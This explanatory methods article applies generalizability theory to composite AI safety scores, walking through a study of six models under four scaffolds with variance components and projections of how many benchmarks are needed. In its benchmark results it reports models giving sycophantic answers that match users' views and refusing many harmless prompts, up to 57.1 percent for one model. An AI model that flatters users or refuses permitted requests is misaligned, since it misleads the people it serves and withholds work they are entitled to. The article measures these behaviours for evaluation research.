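A bootstrap over models also keeps the same benchmarks in every resample, so its interval doesn't include the uncertainty from having only three or four of them. Resampling benchmarks in the same way is a poor solution, because some resamples would contain the same benchmark twice. A benchmark agrees perfectly with itself, so these duplicates would inflate the apparent agreement between benchmarks.

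### Software

| Program | Method | Accepts missing cells | Logistic model for pass/fail data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENOVA (Fortran) | Expected mean squares | No | No |
| torch_measure (Python) | Expected mean squares | No | No |
| lme4 (R) | REML; maximum likelihood for logistic models | Yes | Yes |
| brms (R) | Bayesian | Yes | Yes |

GENOVA dates from 1983 and was written specifically for generalizability theory. The two R programs, lme4 and brms, are general tools for models with several sources of variation, so the analyst has to calculate G and Φ from their output. Hardy and colleagues used both. In either program, the score equation for individual answers looks like this:

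```
safe ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|scaffold) + (1|benchmark) + (1|benchmark:item)
  + (1|model:scaffold) + (1|model:benchmark) + (1|scaffold:benchmark)
  + (1|model:scaffold:benchmark)
  + (1|benchmark:item:model) + (1|benchmark:item:scaffold)
```

Each bracketed term represents one variance component, and the logistic model supplies the residual variance. With only a few models and scaffolds, lme4 will often give a "singular fit" warning, which usually means that it estimated at least one component as zero.

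The Python package, AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), is newer and covers only models crossed with one other facet, with or without repeated runs. It includes a bootstrap over models, sets negative estimates to zero, and stops with an error if any cell is empty. To analyse a composite of benchmark averages, the analyst enters benchmarks in place of items. For the four-model example, the package's formulas give the same components as the hand calculation.

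## A published study of six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks

David Gringras of Harvard University published *Safety Under Scaffolding* in February 2026 and has since revised it substantially. The study applies generalizability theory to a composite safety score, with benchmarks and scaffolds as facets. In the current version, G is 0.251 for a composite of four benchmarks run under four scaffolds, with a 95 percent interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

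### The design

Gringras tested six models, in the versions available in February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered the same items under four configurations, which are the levels of the scaffold facet:

| Configuration | What happens to a question |
|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call, with no scaffold |
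| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt |
| Multi-agent critic | The model answers, a second copy with other instructions reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately, then combines the answers |

In practice, ReAct was often nearly the same as direct prompting. It called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 recorded runs. In the rest, the model answered in a single call, with a prompt slightly different from the one used in direct prompting.

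| Benchmark | Items | What counts as safe | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | The correct answer, which is "unknown" if the passage doesn't say | Answer key |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true answer, not a popular misconception | Answer key |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Answering 375 harmless prompts and refusing 125 harmful ones | Judge (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | An opinion that doesn't simply match the user's | Answer key |

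Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and have an answer key. The four benchmarks have 2,617 items in total, so testing six models in four configurations each produces 62,808 answers.

Gringras preregistered the study, putting the hypotheses and analysis plan on public record before data collection. Under the plan, a scaffold's average effect would count as practically zero if it was within 2 percentage points of zero. The study departed from the plan in several ways. Gringras added Mistral Large 2 to the five registered models. The original sycophancy items turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras registered replacements and kept the old items as a control. A configuration error capped scaffolded answers at 1,024 tokens, half the planned limit.

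Gringras then excluded 2,696 answers, leaving 60,112. Of the excluded answers, 625 were empty, the judge could not score five, and 66 from GPT-5.2 had the wrong prompt on file. The other 2,000 were all the sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro, which had come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding them had a large effect on G.

### Small average effects, large opposite ones

With direct prompting, 75.9 percent of answers were safe. The figure was 75.1 percent under ReAct, 75.0 percent with the critic and 68.6 percent under map-reduce. The first two scaffolds are therefore within the 2-point margin, but their averages combine larger effects on individual benchmarks. The next table gives the change from direct prompting in percentage points:

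| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The critic slightly improved accuracy on BBQ questions whose right answer is "unknown", but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on questions whose passage gives the answer. The wording of the review instructions seems to matter more than the number of steps. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. The mildest instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six. Different wording in the critic's instructions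 could therefore have changed how the models ranked.

The gain on XSTest and OR-Bench under map-reduce is not clearly an improvement in safety. Three-quarters of the prompts are harmless, so a scaffold that makes models refuse less can raise the score even if they also refuse fewer harmful prompts. GPT-5.2 refused 57.1 percent of harmless prompts with direct prompting and 37.1 percent under map-reduce. However, Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 94.4 percent to 83.2 percent.

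On sycophancy, map-reduce had almost no average effect because models moved in opposite directions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were not sycophantic:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change | Sub-questions mention the user's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 | 50.4% of items |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 | 58.0% |
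| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 | 25.8% |

Opus drops from first place to third, and the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 38 points to 16. One possible reason, shown in the last column, is that models sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions when they split a question. Opus avoided sycophancy on 18.7 percent of the items where it did this, compared with 46.0 percent of the others. Llama 4 had a similar gap but copied the user's views half as often. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and it is only a correlation. The items where models repeat the user's views may be harder to begin with.

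### Lost answer options and the format gap

Map-reduce degraded results most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which are both multiple-choice. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to check which prompts included the answer options. The prompt for the splitting step included them in 75 runs. The sub-question prompts included them in 0 of 150 cases for the first sub-question, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. The model was therefore usually answering open-ended sub-questions, without the options in its prompt until it combined the answers.

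Gringras then put the options back into every sub-question and retested five models on 200 items from the two benchmarks. Opus gave 189 safe answers with direct prompting, 157 under map-reduce and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored, recovering about 91 percent of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66 percent, Mistral 63 percent and GPT-5.2 40 percent, while Llama 4 recovered none. Missing options explain much of the loss for some models, but the exact share is uncertain because restoring them also changed the prompt in other ways.

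This led to a separate experiment on answer format. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

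Apart from the control, the gaps are about 5 to 20 points. They reflect changes in both question format and scoring method, because an answer key scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge scored the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could account for part of the gap on the safety benchmarks, although MMLU scores moved in the opposite direction.

The format also changed the ranking. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1 to 42.1 percent in multiple-choice form, but Opus led by 75.0 to 60.0 percent in open-ended form. Answer format is therefore another facet, which the main study didn't vary within a benchmark. Since three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and the fourth is open-ended, some of the disagreement between benchmarks may be due to format.

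### How the variance divides

Gringras calculated how much of the variance in individual safe-or-unsafe answers each factor explains:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100 percent because some cells are missing. "Everything else" is large because it includes chance and differences between items, most of which average out over hundreds of items.

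Models differ at least as much in which benchmarks they do well on (the model × benchmark share, 1.9 percent of variance) as in their overall level (the model share, 1.5 percent). These are the shares to compare when ranking models. Gringras emphasizes that benchmark choice explains about 33 times as much variance as scaffold choice, but the benchmark share, 15.1 percent, mostly reflects that BBQ is easy and the sycophancy benchmark is hard, which doesn't affect the ranking.

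### The reliability coefficient

Gringras based the G-study on the 80 average scores of the five models other than Gemini, which had no valid sycophancy results. Gringras treated scaffold and benchmark as random facets to find out whether a model would keep its position if either changed.

The model component was about 0.00069, and the model × benchmark interaction was about 58.8 percent of the random variance. The study doesn't list the remaining components, but we can work them out approximately from these two figures, the G of 0.251, and a projected G of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks:

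| Component | Variance (approximate) | Share | Averaged over | Contribution to ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0007 | 6% | – | None (universe score) |
| Model × benchmark | 0.0069 | 59% | 4 benchmarks | 0.00173 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.0004 | 3% | 4 scaffolds | 0.00010 |
| Model × scaffold × benchmark, and the remainder | 0.0038 | 32% | 16 combinations | 0.00024 |

The model × scaffold figure is the least certain because, given the rounding in the published numbers, it could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.0006. The error variance totals about 0.0021. The standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points for the universe scores and 4.5 for the errors.

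About five-sixths of the ranking error comes from disagreement between benchmarks. Scaffolds contribute little, even though they had large effects on particular models, because the composite averages over four of them. The swings for Opus and Llama 4 on sycophancy are part of the variance in the last row of the table, which averaging divides by 16. Someone who deploys Opus under map-reduce gets no benefit from that averaging. With a single scaffold, the same components give a G of about 0.18.

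The bootstrap interval of 0.000 to 0.879 comes from 10,000 resamples of the five models, and 18.4 percent of the resamples had a G above 0.70. The interval is so wide partly because Opus gave safe answers 80.5 percent of the time over all conditions, while the other four models were between 66.8 and 70.5 percent. About a third of resamples will not include Opus by chance, and in those the models' averages differ so little that the estimated model component is probably zero or close to it.

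This dependence on Opus is a concern because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, so small choices about prompts or answer extraction could have favoured it. When Gringras repeated the tests of scaffold effects without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear. The published checks on G don't include a run without Opus.

### Why the February version reported zero

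The February version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* reported a G of 0.000, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.752, and a revision dated September 25, 2026 repeated those figures. The estimated model component was negative (−0.00034), and Gringras set it to zero.

The main reason appears to be the mislabelled Gemini answers. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras's post about the February results, lists Gemini as the most sycophantic model, with 6.0 percent of its answers non-sycophantic. On the other three benchmarks, the real Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers 89.6 percent of the time. Gemini therefore seemed to be among the safest models on three benchmarks and the worst on the fourth. Such a reversal greatly increases the model × benchmark interaction, which was 71.4 percent of the random variance in the February results.

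Two later analyses support this explanation. When Gringras applied the current method to the data from before the exclusions, G was again 0.00, so the change in G came from the data rather than the method. Another analysis included Gemini's valid results and left out only the missing ones. G was then 0.37, so Gemini's valid results had not pushed it to zero.

The February version also described scaffolds and benchmarks as fixed facets, while the current one describes them as random. Only the description seems to have been corrected, because the February calculation already treated the model × benchmark interaction as error. If the benchmarks had been fixed, that interaction would have counted toward the universe score.

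In the first version, from February, Gringras concluded from the zero estimate that composite safety scores were "statistically incoherent" and that adding benchmarks would not help, because G stayed at zero even when projected to eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. But with the model component set to zero, the projected G had to be zero however many scaffolds and benchmarks were added, so the projection added no evidence that the models had no consistent differences in safety. The upper end of the interval, 0.752, already showed that the data were compatible with a fairly reliable composite.

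### The sensitivity runs

Gringras reports three alternatives to the main estimate:

| Analysis | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis (five models, 80 cells) | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Before exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| Restricted maximum likelihood (six models, 92 of 96 cells) | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

The run before exclusions includes data known to be wrong, so it is useful only for explaining the February result. The other three runs are defensible and give estimates from 0.25 to 0.58. Their intervals are wide compared with that range and overlap almost completely. The runs therefore show that a single benchmark or model can change the estimate a great deal, but not that one method is better than another.

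Dropping the sycophancy benchmark more than doubled G, although averaging over fewer benchmarks would normally lower it. This means that the sycophancy benchmark ranks the models differently from the others. It also has a lot of influence on the composite because its scores vary the most between models. With direct prompting, the best and worst models are 38.0 points apart on sycophancy, 33.3 on XSTest and OR-Bench, 31.0 on TruthfulQA and only 6.6 on BBQ.

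The 0.58 does not justify leaving sycophancy out, because a composite without it supports a narrower claim, about only bias, truthfulness and refusals. Developers could also raise the G of almost any suite by removing the benchmark whose results agree least with the rest, so a G calculated after such a choice will be too high.

### Other limits

All four benchmarks measure relatively mild problems, and Gringras did not test whether the models would deceive or would help with weapons or cyberattacks. The scaffolds were simple versions written for the study, without web search or other external tools. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items, which could raise or lower Opus's score. Each model answered each item only once under each configuration, so the results cannot separate chance variation between runs from the interactions.

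### The case against composites

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras proposes that developers publish a scorecard with a separate safety rate for each benchmark and configuration, and no overall score. The paper gives two statistical reasons for leaving out the overall score. One is that the scaffold × benchmark interaction is about 3.2 times as large as the average effect of scaffolds. The average effect of a scaffold is therefore a poor guide to its effect on any one benchmark, which is a good reason to report results for each configuration. But the interaction doesn't involve the models, so it can't make a composite's ranking of them unreliable.

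The other reason is the width of the interval for G. Gringras acknowledges that the data can't prove the reliability is zero, but overstates the result by writing that it turns a principled objection to composites into "an empirical constraint". Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution and that benchmark disagreement is the only source of error. If the true G were 0.7, about one study in five of this size would produce an estimate of 0.25 or lower. If the true G were zero, about three in ten would produce an estimate of 0.25 or higher. The result is therefore unsurprising whether the composite is fairly reliable or not reliable at all.

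Gringras has a stronger case for saying that nobody should use this composite to decide whether to deploy a model, because that use requires evidence that the composite is reliable, and the study provides none. The same would be true of almost any composite tested on only five models, so the lack of evidence supports running larger studies as much as it supports using scorecards.

Gringras reports only G, but deployment decisions often depend on whether a score is high enough, and those decisions require Φ. With direct prompting, the average score is 90.8 percent on BBQ and 33.8 percent on sycophancy, so a different sample of four benchmarks could easily move every model's composite by 10 points or more. Including these differences in difficulty in the error gives a Φ of only about 0.04.

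## Projecting how many benchmarks are needed

With the variance components from a G-study, an analyst can predict G for a suite that nobody has run. Rearranging the formula for G gives the number of benchmarks needed to reach a chosen value.

### The formula, solved for benchmarks

For a suite that crosses $n_b$ benchmarks with $n_a$ scaffolds,

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ma}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mab,e}}{n_b n_a}}$$

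The last term combines the three-way interaction and the residual. The formula assumes that new benchmarks are about as long as the old ones, so the terms containing $n_b$ already include error from items. The number of models does not appear in the formula, as *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, points out. Testing more models makes the estimates of the components more precise but doesn't make the composite more reliable.

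To reach a target G, the ranking error can be at most $\sigma^2_m(1-G)/G$. That is three-sevenths of the model component for a target of 0.7, a quarter for 0.8 and a ninth for 0.9. Model × scaffold error uses up part of this allowance however many benchmarks there are. The two terms that contain $n_b$ have to fit into the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n_b}\left(\sigma^2_{mb} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mab,e}}{n_a}\right) = \sigma^2_m\,\frac{1-G}{G} - \frac{\sigma^2_{ma}}{n_a}$$

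Solving for the number of benchmarks gives

$$n_b = \frac{\sigma^2_{mb} + \sigma^2_{mab,e}/n_a}{\sigma^2_{m}\,(1-G)/G \;-\; \sigma^2_{ma}/n_a}$$

rounded up to a whole number.

If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of benchmarks reaches the target. Averaging over more benchmarks removes the disagreement between benchmarks, but the models' different reactions to the scaffolds remain, so G can't rise above $\sigma^2_m/(\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{ma}/n_a)$. Reaching the target then requires more scaffolds or a narrower claim. Other facets have similar ceilings. Hardy and colleagues prove one for the number of items, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* derives one for items scored by language-model judges.

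The agent leaderboard data show how much the answer can depend on scaffolds. The next table puts the components that Hardy and colleagues estimated into the formula, assuming that each benchmark has enough items to make item error negligible:

| Scaffolds | Benchmarks for G = 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 | Highest possible G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 26 | No finite number | 0.82 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | About 150 | 0.90 |
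| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.95 |

At a target of 0.8, adding a second scaffold reduces the number of benchmarks needed by 21. These are capability benchmarks on the log-odds scale, and the scaffold estimates are imprecise, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to a safety suite. But anyone planning a suite with a single scaffold should check the ceiling before adding more benchmarks.

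A suite can add benchmarks without adding items. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of items across all nine benchmarks, instead of using them all in one, would raise G from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full leaderboard cost more than $47,000 to run. They estimated that 14 items from each benchmark would give a G of about 0.71 for $8,144, not counting the work of setting up each benchmark.

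### Spearman–Brown and the average correlation

An analyst who has only a table of benchmark scores under one scaffold can't estimate the scaffold terms. The formula then reduces to one facet. Let *r* be the reliability of a single benchmark, $\sigma^2_m/(\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mb,e})$. The reliability of the mean of *n* benchmarks is

$$G = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. According to Lee and Harris, Charles Spearman and William Brown were the first to see the need to estimate a test's reliability from one administration, and both published on it in 1910. They used the correlation between two halves of a test to predict the reliability of the whole, assuming the halves had equal means and variances. The formula works for any change in length. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a benchmark of 50 items with a reliability of 0.80 reaches 0.89 with 100 items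 and 0.94 with 200.

Solved for *n*, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{G\,(1-r)}{(1-G)\,r}$$

If all the benchmarks have the same spread of scores, *r* is simply the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks across models.

| Average correlation *r* | Benchmarks for G = 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
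| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A suite of five benchmarks, the size of HELM Safety, therefore needs an average correlation of about 0.45 to reach a reliability of 0.8. The required number of benchmarks rises faster and faster as *r* falls. A drop in *r* from 0.7 to 0.6 adds one benchmark to the requirement for 0.8, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 20. When the average correlation is low, a small error in it changes the result substantially, so the estimated number of benchmarks is both large and very uncertain.

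The four imaginary models from the worked example had a model component of 11.1 and an interaction of 166.7, so *r* is 11.1/177.8, or 0.0625. The composite would need 35 benchmarks for a G of 0.7, 60 for 0.8 and 135 for 0.9.

But the average correlation between the three benchmarks in that example is 0.105, not 0.0625, and putting it into the formula gives only 20 benchmarks for 0.7 and 34 for 0.8. The difference comes from benchmark 3, which has the widest spread of scores and no correlation with the other two. Its wider spread gives it more weight in a plain average, but correlations ignore spread. The shortcut is therefore correct only for a composite that first rescales every benchmark to the same spread. For an average of raw percentages, the analyst should calculate *r* from the variance components.

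### The published estimate

*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a G of 0.251 for four benchmarks, which implies an *r* of about 0.08 under the Spearman–Brown formula. At that *r*, the composite would need about 28 benchmarks for a G of 0.7, 48 for 0.8 and 108 for 0.9. Gringras doesn't give these figures, which are calculated here from the published G. The HELM Safety team counted 102 safety benchmarks in March 2024, fewer than a G of 0.9 would require.

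All three are lower bounds if models react differently to scaffolds, because the shortcut treats every part of the ranking error as something that more benchmarks would reduce. The full formula, with the approximate components from the previous section, gives these numbers:

| Suite and claim | Benchmarks for G = 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, ignoring model × scaffold error | 28 | 48 | 108 |
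| Eight scaffolds, generalizing to others | 30 | 60 | About 255 |
| Four scaffolds, generalizing to others | 40 | 102 | No finite number |
| One scaffold, generalizing to others | No finite number | No finite number | No finite number |
| One scaffold, claim limited to that scaffold | 24 | 40 | 90 |

The middle rows depend on the model × scaffold component, which could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.0006 because the published figures are rounded. With four scaffolds, a G of 0.7 would therefore require 33 to 53 benchmarks, and a G of 0.8 would require 66 to about 340. With one scaffold, G would level off at about 0.64, with a range of 0.53 to 0.78 due to the rounding. The numbers in the bottom row are lower because they apply to only one known scaffold, so a company that will deploy its models under that scaffold can reasonably use them.

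Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. With 12 benchmarks and the same number of scaffolds as before, Spearman–Brown gives 0.50 and the full formula gives 0.48. Nearly all of the improvement over 0.251 therefore comes from tripling the number of benchmarks. Doubling only the scaffolds would raise G to about 0.27.

All these projections assume that the additional benchmarks would agree with each other, and with the first four, about as much as the first four agree among themselves.

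### How uncertain the number is

The required number of benchmarks inherits all the uncertainty in the published G. The following table repeats the shortcut for the ends of the 95 percent interval and for two of the alternative analyses in *Safety Under Scaffolding*:

| Starting point | G | Benchmarks for 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 0.879 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
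| Without sycophancy (three benchmarks) | 0.58 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| Restricted maximum likelihood, six models | 0.37 | 16 | 28 | 62 |
| Main estimate | 0.251 | 28 | 48 | 108 |
| Lower end of the interval | 0.000 | No finite number | No finite number | No finite number |

The data are therefore compatible both with a suite that already has more benchmarks than it needs for a reliability of 0.8 and with one that could never reach 0.8, however many benchmarks were added. Reporting the estimate of 48 benchmarks without its interval would badly misrepresent the evidence.

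*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) ran into the same difficulty when estimating how many times to repeat a query in an audit of the brands that language models recommend. For five versions of a question about Valentine's gifts, put to Gemini, G was 0.27 with five runs, and the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.52. The projection was 56 runs, with a lower bound of 19 and no finite upper bound. In 35 percent of the bootstrap draws, there was no variance between the prompts. The paper concludes that these data do not determine how many runs are needed.

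An analyst should include the uncertainty in the projection instead of using only the best estimate. Hardy and colleagues do this by calculating the projected reliability separately for every draw from their Bayesian posterior, which gives a distribution of answers. Averaging the required number of benchmarks over draws doesn't work, because a single draw in which no number is enough makes the average infinite. The median is usable if the analyst also reports the share of such draws. It is often easier to report the probability that a suite of a given size, say 12 benchmarks, has a G of at least 0.7.

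Larger studies would narrow the range, but slowly. Suppose researchers tested 20 unrelated models on 12 benchmarks, found an *r* of 0.08 again, and the errors followed a normal distribution. They would still estimate that a G of 0.8 requires about 48 benchmarks, with a 95 percent interval from about 15 to about 400. With 54 models, the number on the agent leaderboard, the interval would run from the low twenties to about 120. Researchers could then rule out a suite of five benchmarks, but they couldn't choose between 30 and 100.

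### Where 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 come from

These targets are conventions from psychology. Researchers usually credit 0.70 to a 1978 textbook by Jum Nunnally. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) found in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* that Nunnally recommended 0.70 only for the early stages of research, to save time and energy. He recommended 0.80 for basic research, which is mostly about correlations and differences between group averages, and at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, where important decisions depend on one person's score. Of 40 articles that cited the book for the 0.70 rule between 2000 and 2004, only four were about early research or the development of a new scale.

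Deciding whether to release a particular model is much closer to Nunnally's last case than to his first. By that standard, a composite with a G of 0.7 is enough to explore whether a safety score is worth developing, but one used for deployment decisions should reach 0.9 or more. At the published estimate, a G of 0.95 would require about 227 benchmarks.

G is the squared correlation between composite scores and universe scores, so a target for G can be translated into a rate of ranking errors. If both scores follow a normal distribution, a composite will put two randomly chosen models in the wrong order about 18 percent of the time at a G of 0.7, 15 percent at 0.8 and 10 percent at 0.9. At 0.251 the rate is 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The composite will make more errors than these averages when models have similar universe scores, and those are often the models people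 most want to compare.

A fixed target for G has a more basic problem. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2015) calls it misguided to treat a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 as evidence that a test measures individuals precisely, because reliability describes a group and the precision of an individual score depends on the standard error of measurement. If the published study had included some much less safe models and the standard deviation of universe scores had doubled, a G of 0.8 would have required 12 benchmarks instead of 48, even though the error in each model's composite would have been the same for a given number of benchmarks.

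The alternative is to choose the smallest difference between models that the composite should detect. With the approximate components from *Safety Under Scaffolding*, two models' composites over four benchmarks and four scaffolds must differ by about 12.6 percentage points to exceed the 95 percent margin of error. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 35 benchmarks. The interval for that number is still wide, about 18 to 90, because the estimate of benchmark disagreement has only 12 degrees of freedom. Both ends are finite, though, because this calculation doesn't use the model component.

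Reducing the detectable difference to 2 points is probably impossible with four scaffolds, because model × scaffold error alone leaves a margin of about 2.7 points. Gringras considers 2 points the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

### How many tasks human tests needed

Around 1990, several American states began trying practical tasks alongside or instead of multiple-choice tests. The main worry was that examiners would disagree about the marks. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) ran G-studies on three school datasets and two military ones and found that examiners contributed almost no error. The error came mainly from the tasks, because people who did well on one often did badly on another. This person × task interaction, the counterpart of the model × benchmark interaction, made up 48 to 82 percent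 of the total variance.

| Who was tested | On what | G for one task | Tasks for G of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, California science assessment | Five laboratory stations | 0.32 | 8 |
| Pupils, mathematics | Measurement and place value | 0.21 | 15 |
| Navy machinist's mates | Engine-room jobs | 0.19 | 17 |
| Pupils, science | Hands-on experiments | 0.15 | 23 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | Jobs such as first aid and map reading | 0.12 | 35 |

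Each Marine Corps task was much like a benchmark, a small set of items with a scoring rule. It had up to 36 steps that examiners marked right or wrong, and the score was the proportion done correctly. Ranking riflemen reliably took dozens of these tasks. The value of 0.08 implied for one safety benchmark is lower than any of the five in the table, though its interval easily includes them all. A requirement of 20 or 30 benchmarks would not be strange, since educational testers have found similar numbers in several unrelated subjects.

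Supporters of the new tests argued that the tasks were not similar enough. Shavelson and colleagues replied that making them more alike could make them less representative of the subject, and might not make the results more consistent. In one science task, pupils connected circuits to six "mystery boxes" to find out what was inside, and their results still varied considerably from box to box. Designers of safety suites face the same temptation to make their benchmarks more alike, since ten very similar benchmarks would probably reach a high G but generalize only to others of the same kind.

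The study also shows that sampling more of one facet can make up for sampling less of another. To rank schools with a G of about 0.80, the California assessment could test 25 pupils per school on ten tasks, or 100 pupils on five. To measure a school's level without reference to other schools, it would need about 50 pupils on 15 tasks or 100 pupils on 12. Measuring a school's level takes more tasks than ranking because differences in task difficulty then count as error.

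One of the data sets suggests that the number of tasks may not have been the whole problem. Twenty-six pupils did two experiments in May and again in October. The person × task interaction accounted for 32 percent of the variance, but the interaction of person, task and occasion accounted for 59 percent, which means that many pupils did relatively better on one experiment in May and on the other in October. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* recounts a 1997 objection by Cronbach and three co-authors that most such studies give each task only once and so can't separate the two interactions. A safety suite that runs each benchmark once has the same problem, so repeating the same benchmarks might remove some of the apparent disagreement between them.

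## Error from items, judges, prompts and repeated runs

The previous section projected the effect of adding benchmarks. Evaluators who want a more precise composite often keep the same benchmarks and add items, judges or repeated runs. Each of these reduces a different part of the error, but none removes genuine disagreement between benchmarks.

### Why more items stop helping

For a suite that uses one scaffold and has $n_i$ items in each of $n_b$ benchmarks, the relative error variance of the composite is

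$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi:b,e}}{n_b n_i}$$

The first term is the model × benchmark interaction, and the second contains the model × item interaction and chance. Adding items shrinks only the second term.

Take variances of about the size that Gringras's data imply in *Safety Under Scaffolding*: 0.0007 for models and 0.0069 for model × benchmark. Suppose also that the item variance of a single answer is 0.14. (A model that gives safe answers 80 percent of the time has a variance of 0.16 per answer, but part of that is item difficulty, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

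| Benchmarks | Items in each | Total items | Standard error (points) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 4.6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4.2 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4.2 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 2.8 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 1.4 | 0.77 |

With four benchmarks, the standard error can't fall below about 4.15 percentage points, and G can't rise above 0.29, however many items the benchmarks contain. Spreading the original 400 items over 16 benchmarks improves both figures much more than keeping four benchmarks and using a hundred times as many items, provided that results from the shorter benchmarks don't disagree more than results from the longer ones did.

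With these variances, the ratio of item error to benchmark error is about 20/$n_i$ for any number of benchmarks, where $n_i$ is the number of items per benchmark. The two errors are therefore about equal at 20 items per benchmark, and item error is about a tenth of benchmark error at 200. Adding more items beyond 200 makes the ranking very little more reliable.

### Repeated answers and new questions

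An evaluator can also run the same items again. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a model may answer a question safely once and unsafely the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this *prediction noise*. *Data noise* comes from having drawn one set of questions and not another. With N questions and K answers to each, the variance of a benchmark score is

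$$\frac{\text{data variance}}{N} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{NK}$$

so repeated answers reduce only the second term.

Wang measured prediction noise and data noise in paired comparisons, which take the difference between two models' results on each question. Data noise in these comparisons reflects the model × item interaction. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same saved model, and the standard error from prediction noise was about six times that from data noise.

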